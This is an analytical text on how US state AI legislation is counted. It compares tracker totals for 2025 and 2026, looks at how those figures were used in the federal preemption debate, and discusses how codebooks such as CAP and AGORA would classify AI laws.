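A bill may pass one chamber and fail in the other, or pass both and be vetoed. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its 2025 report, governors had signed 11 of the bills that directly affected companies, and 9 more awaited a decision. A count of "passed" bills could therefore have been 11 or 20. New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's decision in September 2025, when RILA's *AI Legislation Across the U.S* (2025), a retail trade association's review of the year, described the state as having passed it. The governor did not sign it until December.

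The stage also determines which text a coder should read, because bills change before they pass. Stanford HAI notes that the final version of Texas's HB 149, a broad AI law from 2025, dropped most of the private-sector obligations in the original proposal. A team that coded the proposal and then marked it "enacted" would record duties that never became law. The AI Index searches only the final texts of state laws for its phrase. Its appendix explains that the team also added AI-related laws from MultiState's tracker that lack the phrase, but the chapter's note on the method omits this.

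An enacted law may not yet bind anyone. AGORA's "enacted" category includes laws that have yet to take effect, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The legislature can also amend, postpone or repeal a law after enacting it, usually by passing another law. Each new act adds one to a simple count of enacted laws, even if it only delays or removes a duty. For instance, California's AB 621 of 2025 extended an existing state law on deepfakes, so counting it as another law would overstate how many separate deepfake laws the state has.

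The different ways a bill or law can end also need separate labels. The Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA dataset uses "defunct" for several of them. Its record for the *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* lists the text as "proposed and/or enacted" by Congress but now defunct, although this was a March 2024 bill that never became law. A law that had bound federal agencies for years before Congress repealed it would get the same label.

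### Choosing the year

A bill introduced in 2025, signed in 2026 and in force from 2027 could be counted in any of those years, depending on which stage the coder uses. Texas's HB 149, for example, became law in June 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025, so a coder who took the year from its title would date it a year late.

The right date to record depends on the research question. Teams can use introduction dates to study when lawmakers took an interest in AI, and signature dates to study when governments made decisions. A team studying the burden on companies needs the date a law starts to apply, which is the hardest to record because it can change. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in 2024, and it was due to apply from February 2026, but the legislature postponed it.

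A law can also have several application dates. The EU's AI Act banned certain uses from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models began that August. Other parts were due later, and some have since been delayed. A team that gives the whole act one date, rather than dating each provision separately, will misdate most of it.

The legislative calendar can create apparent trends in annual counts. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. MultiState found AI-related bills in 45 states in 2024 and in all 50 in 2025, and the calendar probably explains four of the five additional states. The calendar also affects counts of enacted laws. Texas passed 12 AI-related laws in 2025 by the AI Index's count, more than any state except California, but it can pass none in 2026 without a special session. Comparing two-year periods avoids this problem.

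### New laws and laws in force

The number of laws that a legislature passes in a year is a flow. The number in force on a given day is a stock, which changes as follows:

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + laws that begin to apply − laws that cease to apply

Suppose a state begins 2025 with 10 AI laws in force. During the year it repeals two of them and enacts six new ones. Two of the new laws apply immediately, and the other four apply from January 2026. In 2026 the state enacts three more, which apply immediately.

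| Invented example | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New laws enacted (flow) | 6 | 3 |
| Laws in force at year's end (stock) | 10 | 17 |
| All laws enacted so far, if the first 10 were the only earlier ones | 16 | 19 |

One commentator could correctly report that lawmaking halved in 2026, while another could correctly report that the number of laws in force rose by 70%.

The running total in the last row includes laws that were later repealed, although it is easy to mistake for the number of laws in force. Our World in Data charts a total of this kind for the AI-related laws that G20 countries have enacted since 2016.

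The difference between flow and stock matters most where governments can reverse a rule quickly. The Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which updated export controls on advanced chips and some AI models, in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. Stanford HAI still lists it among the AI-related regulations of 2025, which is correct for a count of rules issued that year, but a count of rules in force that December would exclude it.

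### Fields that allow a recount

A dataset that records enough about each item can meet the needs of most readers, who will want different units, stages and dates that no single total can cover.

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Parent act and section number | Merging sections into whole acts, or splitting acts |
| Type of instrument | Removing simple resolutions while keeping joint ones |
| Bill numbers in both chambers, with links to companions and earlier versions | Counting proposals instead of bills |
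| Link to any law that absorbed the text | Calculating success rates |
| Separate dates for introduction, passage by each chamber, signature or veto, application, amendment and repeal | Counting by any stage or year, and calculating the stock |
| Reason for ending | Separating lapsed bills, vetoed bills and repealed laws |
| Version of the text that coders read | Checking whether the codes describe the final law |
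| Date and version of the dataset | Repeating an earlier count |

Existing datasets have some of these fields. The Policy Agendas Project's *Public Laws Data Codebook* (2015) describes a dataset with one row for each US federal law since 1948. It includes bill numbers from both chambers and, from 2008, the dates of introduction, passage by each chamber and signature. It also marks commemorative laws, such as those that name a federal building, so users can leave them out. But it doesn't record when laws began to apply or were repealed, so users can't tell how many were in force at a given time. They also can't use the topic codes to find the AI sections of a defence act, because each law gets only one code.

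AGORA makes it easier to change what counts as one law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's page for *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* links the section to its parent act, so a user can put the act back together. The downloadable data also divide most documents into segments and mark the segments that have no legal effect or no connection to AI. AGORA is weaker on dates because it gives only two for each document, the date it was proposed and the date its status last changed. When a law ends, the end date replaces the enactment date.

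Users can partly work around this by checking older releases, which may still include the missing date. The team numbers its releases, such as version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). Dated releases also help when a tracker adds items to a past year. On 21 November 2025, MultiState had counted 136 enacted laws for that year, and its public page now lists 145. With a saved copy of the November list, a user could check whether the nine extra laws were signed later, found later or added because a rule changed.

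## One year of US state AI legislation counted in different ways

Published counts of AI bills introduced in US state legislatures in 2025 range from 56 to 1,208. Counts of AI laws enacted by states that year range from 6 to 219. Differences in inclusion rules, legislative stages and dates explain much of the spread, but some of it has no clear explanation.

### The totals for 2025

Several groups besides the trackers described so far published totals. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, analyses a database that Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab built from state legislative records. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses a list from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, announced its total in October. *Where State AI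 Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives figures from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts laws on data centres separately.

The NCSL figures in the table are second-hand. The Future of Privacy Forum reports 1,033 bills on NCSL's list, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan attribute a count of 589 private-sector bills to NCSL, and the Cato Institute gives the number of measures that passed.

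| Who counted | What counts | Date of count | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Almost anything that touches AI | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| MultiState | The same | 21 November | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState | Only laws with mandates on private developers or deployers | 21 November | – | 26 |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | Broad | 11 August | 1,065 active | 219 |
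| NCSL | Broad | 2025 sessions | 1,033 | About 100 "adopted or enacted" |
| NCSL | "Private sector" bills | 2025 sessions | 589 | – |
| Transparency Coalition | "AI-related" bills | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 |
| Brookings, in Dawson and colleagues | Measures "related to AI" | 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies | September | 210 | 20, of which 9 unsigned |
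| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | Bills that bind private organisations across sectors | July | 56 | 6 |
| Stanford HAI | Laws with the phrase "artificial intelligence", plus additions | Whole year | – | 150 |
| NYU, in Brennen | AI laws without data centre laws | Whole year | – | 159 |

MultiState's totals kept rising through the autumn. RILA quoted more than 1,080 bills and 118 laws in September. The year-end figures come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

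### Introduced bills

The broadest counts, by NCSL, Vanderbilt and MultiState, are fairly close, at somewhat more than 1,000 bills each. MultiState counted later, which probably explains part of the difference. The IAPP counted only 56 because its tracker leaves out bills that concern a single sector.

The figure of 589 is harder to explain. The Future of Privacy Forum's breakdown of NCSL's list has two other numbers for what sounds like the same thing. About 108 bills (10.5%) are in the category "private sector use", while 295 set obligations on industry. The category may be small because a bill on health insurers' software would fall under "health use" instead. But neither account explains why 589 bills count as "private sector" when only 295 put obligations on industry.

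The same breakdown shows how much the Forum's own exclusions matter. About 76% of the 210 bills it tracked, or 160, set obligations on industry. If it coded both lists the same way, its tracker leaves out at least 135 bills from NCSL's list that bind companies. They probably concern topics it excludes, such as elections and housing. (The Forum's codes for NCSL's list also cover only 980 of the 1,033 bills, so the 295 may be slightly low.)

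Two teams can also classify the same list of bills differently. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) sorts NCSL's bills by theme and puts 223 under "public-sector governance", including 46 on education. In the Forum's breakdown, "government use" accounts for 12.5% of the list, or about 129 bills, and education has its own categories. Government's share of state AI bills is therefore about a fifth in the first breakdown and an eighth in the second.

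### Enacted laws

Comparing counts from the same few weeks removes most of the effect of dates. Brennen counted 121 AI laws enacted by states by 1 July 2025. On 20 June, Poynter (2025) reported at least 75 new measures, citing NCSL. Dawson and colleagues counted 22 on 27 June. They note that counts "may somewhat vary" because trackers use different criteria, but Brennen's total is more than five times theirs.

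The Brookings data appear to miss a large group of laws. In those data, none of the 53 bills on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material had become law by 27 June. MultiState counted 65 new laws on deepfakes by November, and it is unlikely that all 65 were enacted after 27 June, because most legislatures finish their sessions by July.

Vanderbilt's count of 219 laws is the other outlier. Vanderbilt counted about as many active bills in August as MultiState did in September, but nearly twice as many laws. A broad inclusion rule can't easily explain this, since it should raise both counts. Including adopted resolutions could explain part of the difference, but Winters and Weiland describe all 219 as "signed into law" and do not say what kinds of measures they are.

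The date of Vanderbilt's count also affects which states appear most active. Winters and Weiland use the count to show that 62% of the AI laws came from states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024, and that California ranked 12th. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September and several more AI bills in October. For the whole year, Stanford HAI ranks California first with 20 laws, ahead of Texas with 12 and New York with 10.

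The three largest totals for the whole year are close: 144 from MultiState, 150 from Stanford HAI and 159 from NYU. Stanford HAI added laws from MultiState's tracker to its own search results, so those two totals do not independently confirm each other. NYU's total would be 196 if it included the 37 data centre laws that it lists separately.

NCSL's figure of about 100 is well below all three, and the accounts that quote it do not explain the gap. The figure's meaning may also have changed as people repeated it. The Cato Institute wrote of measures "adopted or enacted", but *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) refers to "roughly 100 new laws".

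MultiState's November analysis gives the share of bills that became law as 10%, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12%. The true rate is slightly higher still, because MultiState counted New York's companion bills separately among the introduced bills but merged them in the list of enacted laws. Two of the Virginia laws on the 2025 list became law in 2024, as part of a session that began that year.

### Laws that put duties on companies

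MultiState counts 26 laws that affect companies and the Future of Privacy Forum counts 20, but only 12 measures appear on both lists.

Timing explains four of the eight measures that only the Forum lists. New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature, and MultiState added it at the end of the year. Three California bills, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, had passed the legislature when the Forum published its list, but they do not appear among MultiState's enacted laws. The other four measures are laws that MultiState left out of its group of laws with mandates. Arkansas's law on who owns AI-generated content is easy to classify because it creates no duty, but Montana's SB 212 is harder because it includes a risk-management duty for critical infrastructure.

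MultiState lists 14 laws that the Forum does not. Some fall under the Forum's exclusions, such as a New York law on software that coordinates rents (housing) and Utah's SB 332 (a change of date). The 14 also include laws in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas that restrict the use of AI in decisions about insurance coverage for medical care. The Forum has a health category, and none of its stated exclusions clearly covers these laws.

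Most of the 26 laws with mandates in MultiState's count regulate businesses that use AI, although people often describe them as laws that regulate AI companies. Ten are in the two groups that cover developers, and the other 16 cover deployers, which include public utilities, schools and a food delivery platform. The 26 also leave out some duties on technology companies. For example, Texas's SB 441 requires AI apps and websites that host deepfakes to remove sexual ones within 72 hours of a reasonable request, but MultiState groups it with deepfake laws. By the end of the year, the number of laws with mandates had risen to 28 of 144.

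The Future of Privacy Forum reports that about 9% of the bills it tracked passed (20 of 210), but the 210 include bills on the government's own use of AI and the 20 do not. Among the roughly 160 bills with obligations on industry, the rate is closer to 12.5%. The Forum's full report also describes most of the successful bills as concerning government use or state investment, which cannot be true of the 20 it lists. Its breakdown of enacted bills by party does include government-use bills, and the percentages (59.5% Democratic, 40.5% Republican) require at least 37 bills.

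### Bill counts in the argument for federal preemption

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 pending state AI bills and said that preemption "could eliminate them instantly".

By May the number had reached 1,000. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, calculated that lawmakers were introducing almost eight AI bills a day, and called on Congress either to preempt state rules or to pause new ones. Their 1,000 included some federal bills. They also wrote that most state AI bills "look to preemptively regulate in some fashion". By the Future of Privacy Forum's coding, about 70% of the bills on NCSL's list put no obligation on industry. This makes the total weaker evidence of the burden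 on developers, but their claim could still be right, since a limit on police use of facial recognition is also regulation "in some fashion".

The proposed ten-year moratorium was then part of a budget bill in Congress. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025, but the number stayed in use. In December, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of certain broadband funds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the order by citing more than 1,000 bills "creating a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". About seven in eight of that year's bills had not become law.

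In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard. David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, complained of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways" (The Next Web, 2026). *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that Sacks also cited "1,200" bills introduced that year. That figure matches MultiState's total for 2025.

Others used the counts more carefully. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) called more than 800 bills a "remarkable volume of regulatory interest", which is accurate because a count of introduced bills measures interest.

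Opponents of preemption have also chosen convenient numbers. Winters and Weiland point out that 1,000 bills are only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 that state legislatures consider in a year. That share is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, which do not have to comply with the other 249,000. They also argue that "very few" AI bills became law, but their own figure is 21%, while MultiState puts the average for all state bills at less than 15%.

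### How many of the 1,000 bills regulate developers

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, draws partly on other people's analyses in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. Adler sets aside the 40% of the 1,000 bills that were unrelated to AI and estimates that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. Some would have helped the industry.

By these estimates, 600 of 1,000 bills are about AI and 60 would put specific requirements on developers. Adler adds that about 80% of state bills fail. If the 60 passed at the average rate, about 12 would become law. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered to frontier AI companies.

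The percentages are one person's rounded judgements. The test for requirements covers only developers, so a bill that made employers audit their hiring software could be counted in the 90%. This probably explains much of the difference from the Future of Privacy Forum, which found obligations on industry in about 30% of NCSL's bills. That is three times Adler's share, even though Adler's excludes unrelated bills. Adler's estimate is useful for debating whether states are hampering AI developers, but it would understate what hospitals, landlords and employers might have to do.

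Adler's result is consistent with the view of at least one person on the other side of the debate, Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump administration. Winters and Weiland cite him as saying that only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation.

Hayden's memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, counts enacted laws instead. Using data from NCSL and MultiState, it covers 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, starting with the first legislative sessions after ChatGPT's release. Only 33 of these laws (12%), from 12 states, contain rules specifically for developers or deployers. Hayden concludes that this "hardly constitutes a dangerous 'patchwork'", but is open to a narrower federal standard.

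The share is 12% partly because Hayden deliberately includes laws that are only loosely connected to AI, such as 43 budget laws, some of which fund wildfire forecasting or university courses. Without the budget laws, the share of laws with rules for developers or deployers would rise to about 14%, assuming that none of the 33 laws with such rules is a budget law.

The coding also seems uneven. Hayden quotes MultiState's 26 laws from 2025 alongside the memo's own 33, as if the two counts measured the same thing. But MultiState's 26 laws come from 13 states, one more than Hayden finds over three years, so Hayden must have used a stricter test or missed some laws. One heading in the memo gives 20 laws on economic development, while the text below it gives 26. The general finding that most state AI laws do not directly regulate AI businesses still holds, because MultiState reached a similar result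 for 2025 with its own coding.

### Why a few strict bills can matter

Showing that only a small share of state laws are strict does not settle the argument for preemption. Frazier and Thierer accept that many state bills are harmless, and they praise those that study AI or encourage its use in government. They object mainly to bills that set safety rules for frontier models and bills against discrimination by algorithms.

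One such law can affect developers everywhere, since a company that trains or sells a model in California can't easily make a different version for each state. The RAISE Act, as Frazier and Thierer described it in May 2025, would have required an annual third-party inspection. If several states passed similar laws, developers might need different auditors who applied different standards. On this argument, the cost to developers depends on how strict the laws are and how much they conflict, so five strict, conflicting laws could cost more than a hundred lenient, compatible ones.

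Vague terms add to the cost. Many bills require "reasonable care" or apply to "consequential decisions", and companies may not know how to comply until courts have interpreted these terms. Large companies can afford lawyers to deal with this more easily than small ones can. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, makes the same point, saying that "some" of the 1,000 proposals would impose significant costs, hardest on startups. The firm invests in startups and so has a stake in the outcome, but its wording is more accurate than the claim that 1,000 bills form a patchwork.

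Introduced bills can matter even if they fail. They show what legislators want, and they often return, as California's SB 1047 did when it was vetoed and later followed by SB 53. A startup planning to release a product in two years has reason to follow such bills, and may delay or change the product because of a rule that never takes effect. A count of enacted laws misses this burden, but a count of all introduced bills measures it poorly because most of them would never have applied to the startup.

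Events since then support both sides. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law, so the first two frontier laws conflict much less than critics feared. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, and the bill its legislature passed adds yearly third-party audits. By contrast, none of about a dozen broad bills on algorithmic discrimination passed in 2025, by MultiState's account, and in 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law on the subject.

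Adler asks critics to name the contradictions between state laws instead of citing a total to imply that they exist. Comparing the audit and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois would test the patchwork argument more fairly than any count in the table.

### Counts for 2026

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but by the middle of the year slightly fewer had become law.

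Brennen's comparison is the cleanest because NYU's figures cover both years up to the same date. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down 10% from 121 a year earlier. Laws on data centres rose from 27 to 28. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states without one, including California, were still in session.

Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws. The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation for part of the fall. The four states that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years all passed AI laws in 2025, so they could account for four states of the ten-state fall. They might also account for the whole fall in the number of laws, since Texas alone passed 12.

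The number of introduced bills appears to be rising. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, MultiState's tracker had more than 1,561 bills from 45 states by March 2026, already more than its total for all of 2025. Some of the increase may be bills carried over from the previous year. The Free State Foundation reports that NCSL's tracker had just over 800 on 20 March. That figure may not be comparable with the 781 that Bloomberg Government gave at the end of March 2025, which was a count of pending bills and may come from a different tracker.

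Most descriptions of the year stress growth. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that state AI legislation "continues trending upward", and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. In December, the technology industry association CCIA (2026) described regulation as "expanding" in the headline announcing its yearly review of state AI bills. These statements are compatible with NYU's lower number of enacted laws if they refer to bills or to how much the new laws require.

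Growth is clearest in chatbot legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) refers to nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, whereas chatbots made up less than 4% of the 210 bills the Forum tracked in 2025. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. A tracker that covered only chatbots would show a steep rise in regulation in the same months that NYU's total for all AI laws fell.

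## Writing a codebook: lessons from policy-agenda projects

The University of Florida and the Future of Privacy Forum sorted the same list of state AI bills but assigned different shares of them to government, partly because each team used its own categories. Political scientists have coded government activity since the early 1990s, long enough to learn which rules keep a codebook usable as politics changes. Those rules are meant for tracking ordinary policy areas over decades, which makes a new subject like AI hard to find.

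### From one book to a million records

In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, which traced how attention to nuclear power, pesticides and other issues rose and fell across more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. *Comparative Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) explains that coding on this scale was possible because coders worked from published indexes, read only the title or abstract of each item, and recorded its date and a few other details. These records were enough to show how much attention an issue received, and students could learn to code quickly and accurately.

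Baumgartner and Jones then asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a database of every congressional hearing since 1947. The foundation rejected the proposal because it seemed impossible, but later paid for much of the work. The resulting US Policy Agendas Project now has records of more than a million government activities. AGORA, whose annotators read each document in full, has just over 1,000.

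Christoffer Green-Pedersen started a Danish version in the early 2000s, and teams elsewhere followed. Together they form the Comparative Agendas Project (CAP), which by 2019 had data on 18 countries, the European Union and two US states. Its members share data but no single theory. For example, some study how newspapers influence parliaments, and others study budgets.

Policy-agenda codebooks group subtopics, such as health insurance (302), under major topics, such as health (3). The American team built the first codebook from congressional hearings, so it reflected what Congress talked about. When the team later coded newspapers, it had to add codes for weather reports, fires and obituaries.

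### One code for the main subject

The U.S. Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) tells coders to give each item one code, for its "single predominant, substantive policy area". Politicians have limited time, and the project measures how they divide it. With one code per item, the shares of all topics add up to 100%. If health rises from 8% of hearings to 12%, the combined share of all other topics must fall by four percentage points.

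Some items have no single main subject. If a hearing covers both water pollution and air pollution, coders use the general code for the environment. If an item is split equally between two major topics, such as drinking water (701) and hydroelectricity (802), they choose the lower-numbered code. The American team calls this tie-break arbitrary and says coders rarely need it.

The tie-break would also be biased against coding AI bills as technology. Technology is topic 17, so a bill divided equally between technology and health (3), labour (5), transport (10) or defence (16) would never be coded as technology. A tie would be coded as technology only if the other topic were one of the few with a higher number, such as foreign trade (18).

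### Policies, not targets

Coders also have to separate a policy from the people or problem it is aimed at, and from the tool the government uses. A mental health programme for veterans goes under mental illness, not veterans' affairs, and a change to the tax deduction for home mortgages goes under mortgages, not tax.

This can scatter a subject such as terrorism across several categories. The American team puts airline security under air transport, protection against bioterrorism under public health, and protection of nuclear plants under nuclear energy. An attack abroad by a foreign group goes under international terrorism, and the Department of Homeland Security's budget goes under civil defence.

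The team's reason is historical consistency. After 2001 the US government renamed many of its activities as homeland security. If coders had followed the new names, attention to air transport would have appeared to fall when Congress was in fact spending much of its time on airports. AI creates the same risk. A legislature that funded university computing in 2015 might fund the same laboratories as "AI research" in 2025, and a coder who followed the label would wrongly record a new policy.

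The American team makes a few exceptions. For instance, coders put a limit on firearms in Washington, D.C. under the capital's affairs instead of weapons control, so anyone who studies gun laws has to look in both categories.

### Splitting codes and merging them

Under another rule, which Jones jokingly calls the "prime directive", a team may split a code or add a new one but may never combine existing codes. This is because users can undo a split by adding the parts together, but would have to reread the items to undo a merger. Many European teams, for example, divided immigration into detailed subtopics because it is a much larger part of their politics than it was of the American codebook. Researchers who want a single figure for immigration can still add up the subtopics.

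In practice the teams have broken the rule. In 2014 the American team merged three codes for alcohol and drug abuse into one, and eight codes for foreign countries and regions into another. The team had written the country codes in the 1990s, but they still reflected a Cold War view of the world, with one code for the Soviet Union and its former republics. In a chapter of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues, Shaun Bevan, who led the work on CAP's master codebook (the common version to which national teams match their data), explains that teams had no agreed place for countries such as Turkey and Egypt, so the same code covered different countries in different datasets. Merging the codes lost information, but the distinctions were of little use for comparison because each team drew them differently.

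### No codes for direction or framing

CAP's codes record what a bill is about, not whether it is left-wing or right-wing, strict or lenient. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a bill that sets a minimum wage. It looks left-wing, but it might replace a higher minimum, or raise the wage while making it easier to dismiss workers. To code direction, a coder would need to know the political background of every bill, and what counts as left or right on an issue can change over the decades.

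The same reasoning applies to framing, the way people present an issue. For their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones recorded whether each item promoted or criticised the industry concerned. But when they moved on to hearings on all subjects, they couldn't find a definition that worked for every topic.

As a result, a CAP count of health insurance bills rises whether legislators tighten the rules or relax them. An AI count without codes for direction has the same limitation, which matters more when people use the count as evidence of over-regulation. Direction is hard to code for AI too. California's SB 53, for example, puts duties on frontier developers but also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

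Still, a team that covers only AI can attempt to code positions, which CAP could not do. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that the obstacles may not apply to narrower projects, and they encourage others to add such codes. Researchers on abortion and stem-cell policy have done so by starting from CAP's lists of items on those subjects and then defining the positions people took on each.

### Keeping the source text

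Whenever possible, CAP's datasets include the text that coders used and a link to the original document. Users can then check a code, dispute it or add codes of their own. If a category proves to be a bad one, a later team can recode the items without collecting them again.

AGORA's team keeps the full text of most documents, so researchers can use the archive to study questions that AGORA's own codes did not anticipate. According to CSET, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recoded more than 1,000 AGORA documents using other sets of categories, including the stage of an AI system's life and the actors involved. The copies are unofficial, though, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that they may differ from the final versions, particularly for bills that had not yet become law when the team collected them.

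### Where AI bills would go

The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* has no code for AI. The closest is 1709, "Computers", which covers the computer industry, regulation of the internet and computer security. Most AI bills would fall under other codes, because their main subject is the activity in which people use AI. Applying the published descriptions to some common types of bill gives roughly these results.

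| AI measure | Likely CAP code |
|---|---|
| Limits on AI in health insurance decisions | 302, health insurance |
| Bias audits for hiring software | 200, civil rights (general) |
| Safety rules for self-driving cars | 1002, highways |
| Ban on AI-generated sexual images of children | 1207, child abuse |
| Labels on deepfakes in election advertising | 2012, political campaigns |
| Export controls on AI chips | 1803, exports |
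| Safety frameworks for frontier models | 1709, computers |

A researcher who used code 1709 to measure attention to AI would find only the last of these. They would also count bills on cryptocurrency and net neutrality, which the American team lists as examples for the code.

Adding an AI code would not solve this. The new code would take items from health, transport, defence and many other topics, rather than split one existing code. If coders moved the health insurance bills into it, attention to health would appear to fall, but if they left those bills where they were, the new code would miss most of what legislators do about AI.

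A separate yes-or-no field would avoid the conflict. A bill on AI in health insurance would keep its health insurance code and also get a "yes" for AI. Several CAP teams did this with countries: they recorded each item's topic code as well as which countries appeared in it. The drawback is the cost of adding the field to old items. Bevan reports that CAP's teams considered extending the country fields to every project but could not afford it.

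### The objection that CAP misses the problem

Bevan writes that perhaps the most common criticism of CAP is its focus on policies over targets, and cites Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin's *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (2015) as an example. The objection is that the codes do not record the problem a government is trying to solve. For example, the terrorism code does not show how governments responded to terrorism, because most of the response is coded under air transport, policing, immigration and other topics.

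Bevan accepts that a complete picture of terrorism policy would take more work, but calls this a choice and not a flaw. He gives the financial crisis of the late 2000s as another case. Governments responded with bank rules, job schemes, help for new businesses and welfare changes, and then with spending cuts that touched nearly every policy area. A code for the crisis would have drawn items from almost all the others. Researchers interested in a particular target, he argues, can find it by searching the raw data. (Jones also published a reply to Dowding and colleagues, which the Comparative Agendas Project presents as a deeper look at measurement in the social sciences.)

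Bevan's answer works best when documents name their target. A bill on airline security after 2001 probably mentions terrorism, but a job scheme may never mention the financial crisis that prompted it. AI falls somewhere between these cases, and a keyword search for it has the usual errors, returning documents that mention AI only in passing and missing those that use synonyms.

Search results also depend on how much text the dataset contains. If coders worked from titles and the team saved only those, a search will miss anything that appears only in the body of the bill. CAP's approach is good for following a policy area over decades, but a study of AI needs either full texts and a tested search, or coders who look for AI from the start.

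### AGORA's 77 codes

AGORA's annotators can apply any number of codes to a document. The 77 codes fall into five groups:

- **Risk factors** are features of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias. The team adapted these codes from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- **Harms** are the consequences that a document is meant to prevent, such as injury or financial loss.
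- **Governance strategies** are the means it uses, such as evaluation, disclosure or a new institution. This is the largest group.
- **Incentives for compliance** include fines, subsidies and access to public contracts.
- **Application domains** are the sectors in which people use the AI, such as health care or defence.

With the groups, an annotator can record the problem, the tool and the sector of the same law, rather than having to choose one as under CAP's single code. Arnold and colleagues found that documents had a median of 8 codes and an average of 10.2 in May 2024, with a range of 0 to 43.

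When most documents have several codes, the percentages of documents with each code add up to far more than 100%, and attention to bias can rise without attention to anything else falling. Researchers can calculate a code's share by dividing by the number of documents or by the total number of code assignments, and the results differ. If 30 of 100 documents address bias, and the 100 documents have 1,000 code assignments in total, bias appears in 30% of documents but makes up 3% of code assignments.

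Long documents can also dominate the results, because they have more chances to mention each harm and one passage is enough for a code to apply. Suppose a long law regulates bias in hiring and separately funds AI in hospitals. It would get both the bias and health care codes, so a search for laws on bias in health care would find it by mistake. AGORA's team now divides most documents into segments and codes each one, which lets users check whether two codes come from the same segment. Some documents still have codes only for the whole text.

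Digital Policy Alert also tags passages within AI rules, so that users can find the matching provisions in laws from different jurisdictions.

### One law under both schemes

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, limits how health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and may not rely only on data about groups. It must not discriminate, regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must review its performance periodically. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional can make that decision.

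A coder using the U.S. Policy Agendas Project's codebook has four plausible options. Code 1709 (computers) is the easiest to rule out, since the law regulates insurers' decisions and the software is only the means. Code 1505 (insurance regulation) mainly concerns the insurance industry in general, with examples such as car and life insurance. Code 323 (regulation of health care providers and insurers) is a close match because its examples include appeals processes. But under a note in that entry, consumer protections in insurance belong in 302 (health insurance), so 302 is the best choice.

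The coder could probably have reached the same answer from the title, "Health care coverage: utilization review". But the title does not mention AI, so a search of titles would miss the law.

AGORA's published definitions lead to several codes, although its annotators might decide some of them differently.

| AGORA code | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | The software must not discriminate |
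| Harm to physical health or safety | Probably | The software must not harm patients, but the law does not say what kind of harm |
| Evaluation | Yes | Insurers must review how the software performs |
| Access to business opportunities | No | The AI rules offer no advantage in winning contracts or licences |
| Health care (application domain) | Yes | Insurers use the software to decide on treatment |
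| Transportation (application domain) | No | The law does not concern vehicles |

Penalties are harder to code. SB 1120 adds its AI rules to an older section of law on how insurers review treatment. Another paragraph of that section lets the regulator penalise health plans that violate any of the section's requirements, but it doesn't mention AI. AGORA's annotators are supposed to ignore material unrelated to AI and to code each segment without following cross-references. Under these instructions, one annotator might leave out the penalty, while another might include it because it enforces the AI rules. If it were left out, SB 1120 would appear in a list of AI laws without penalties.

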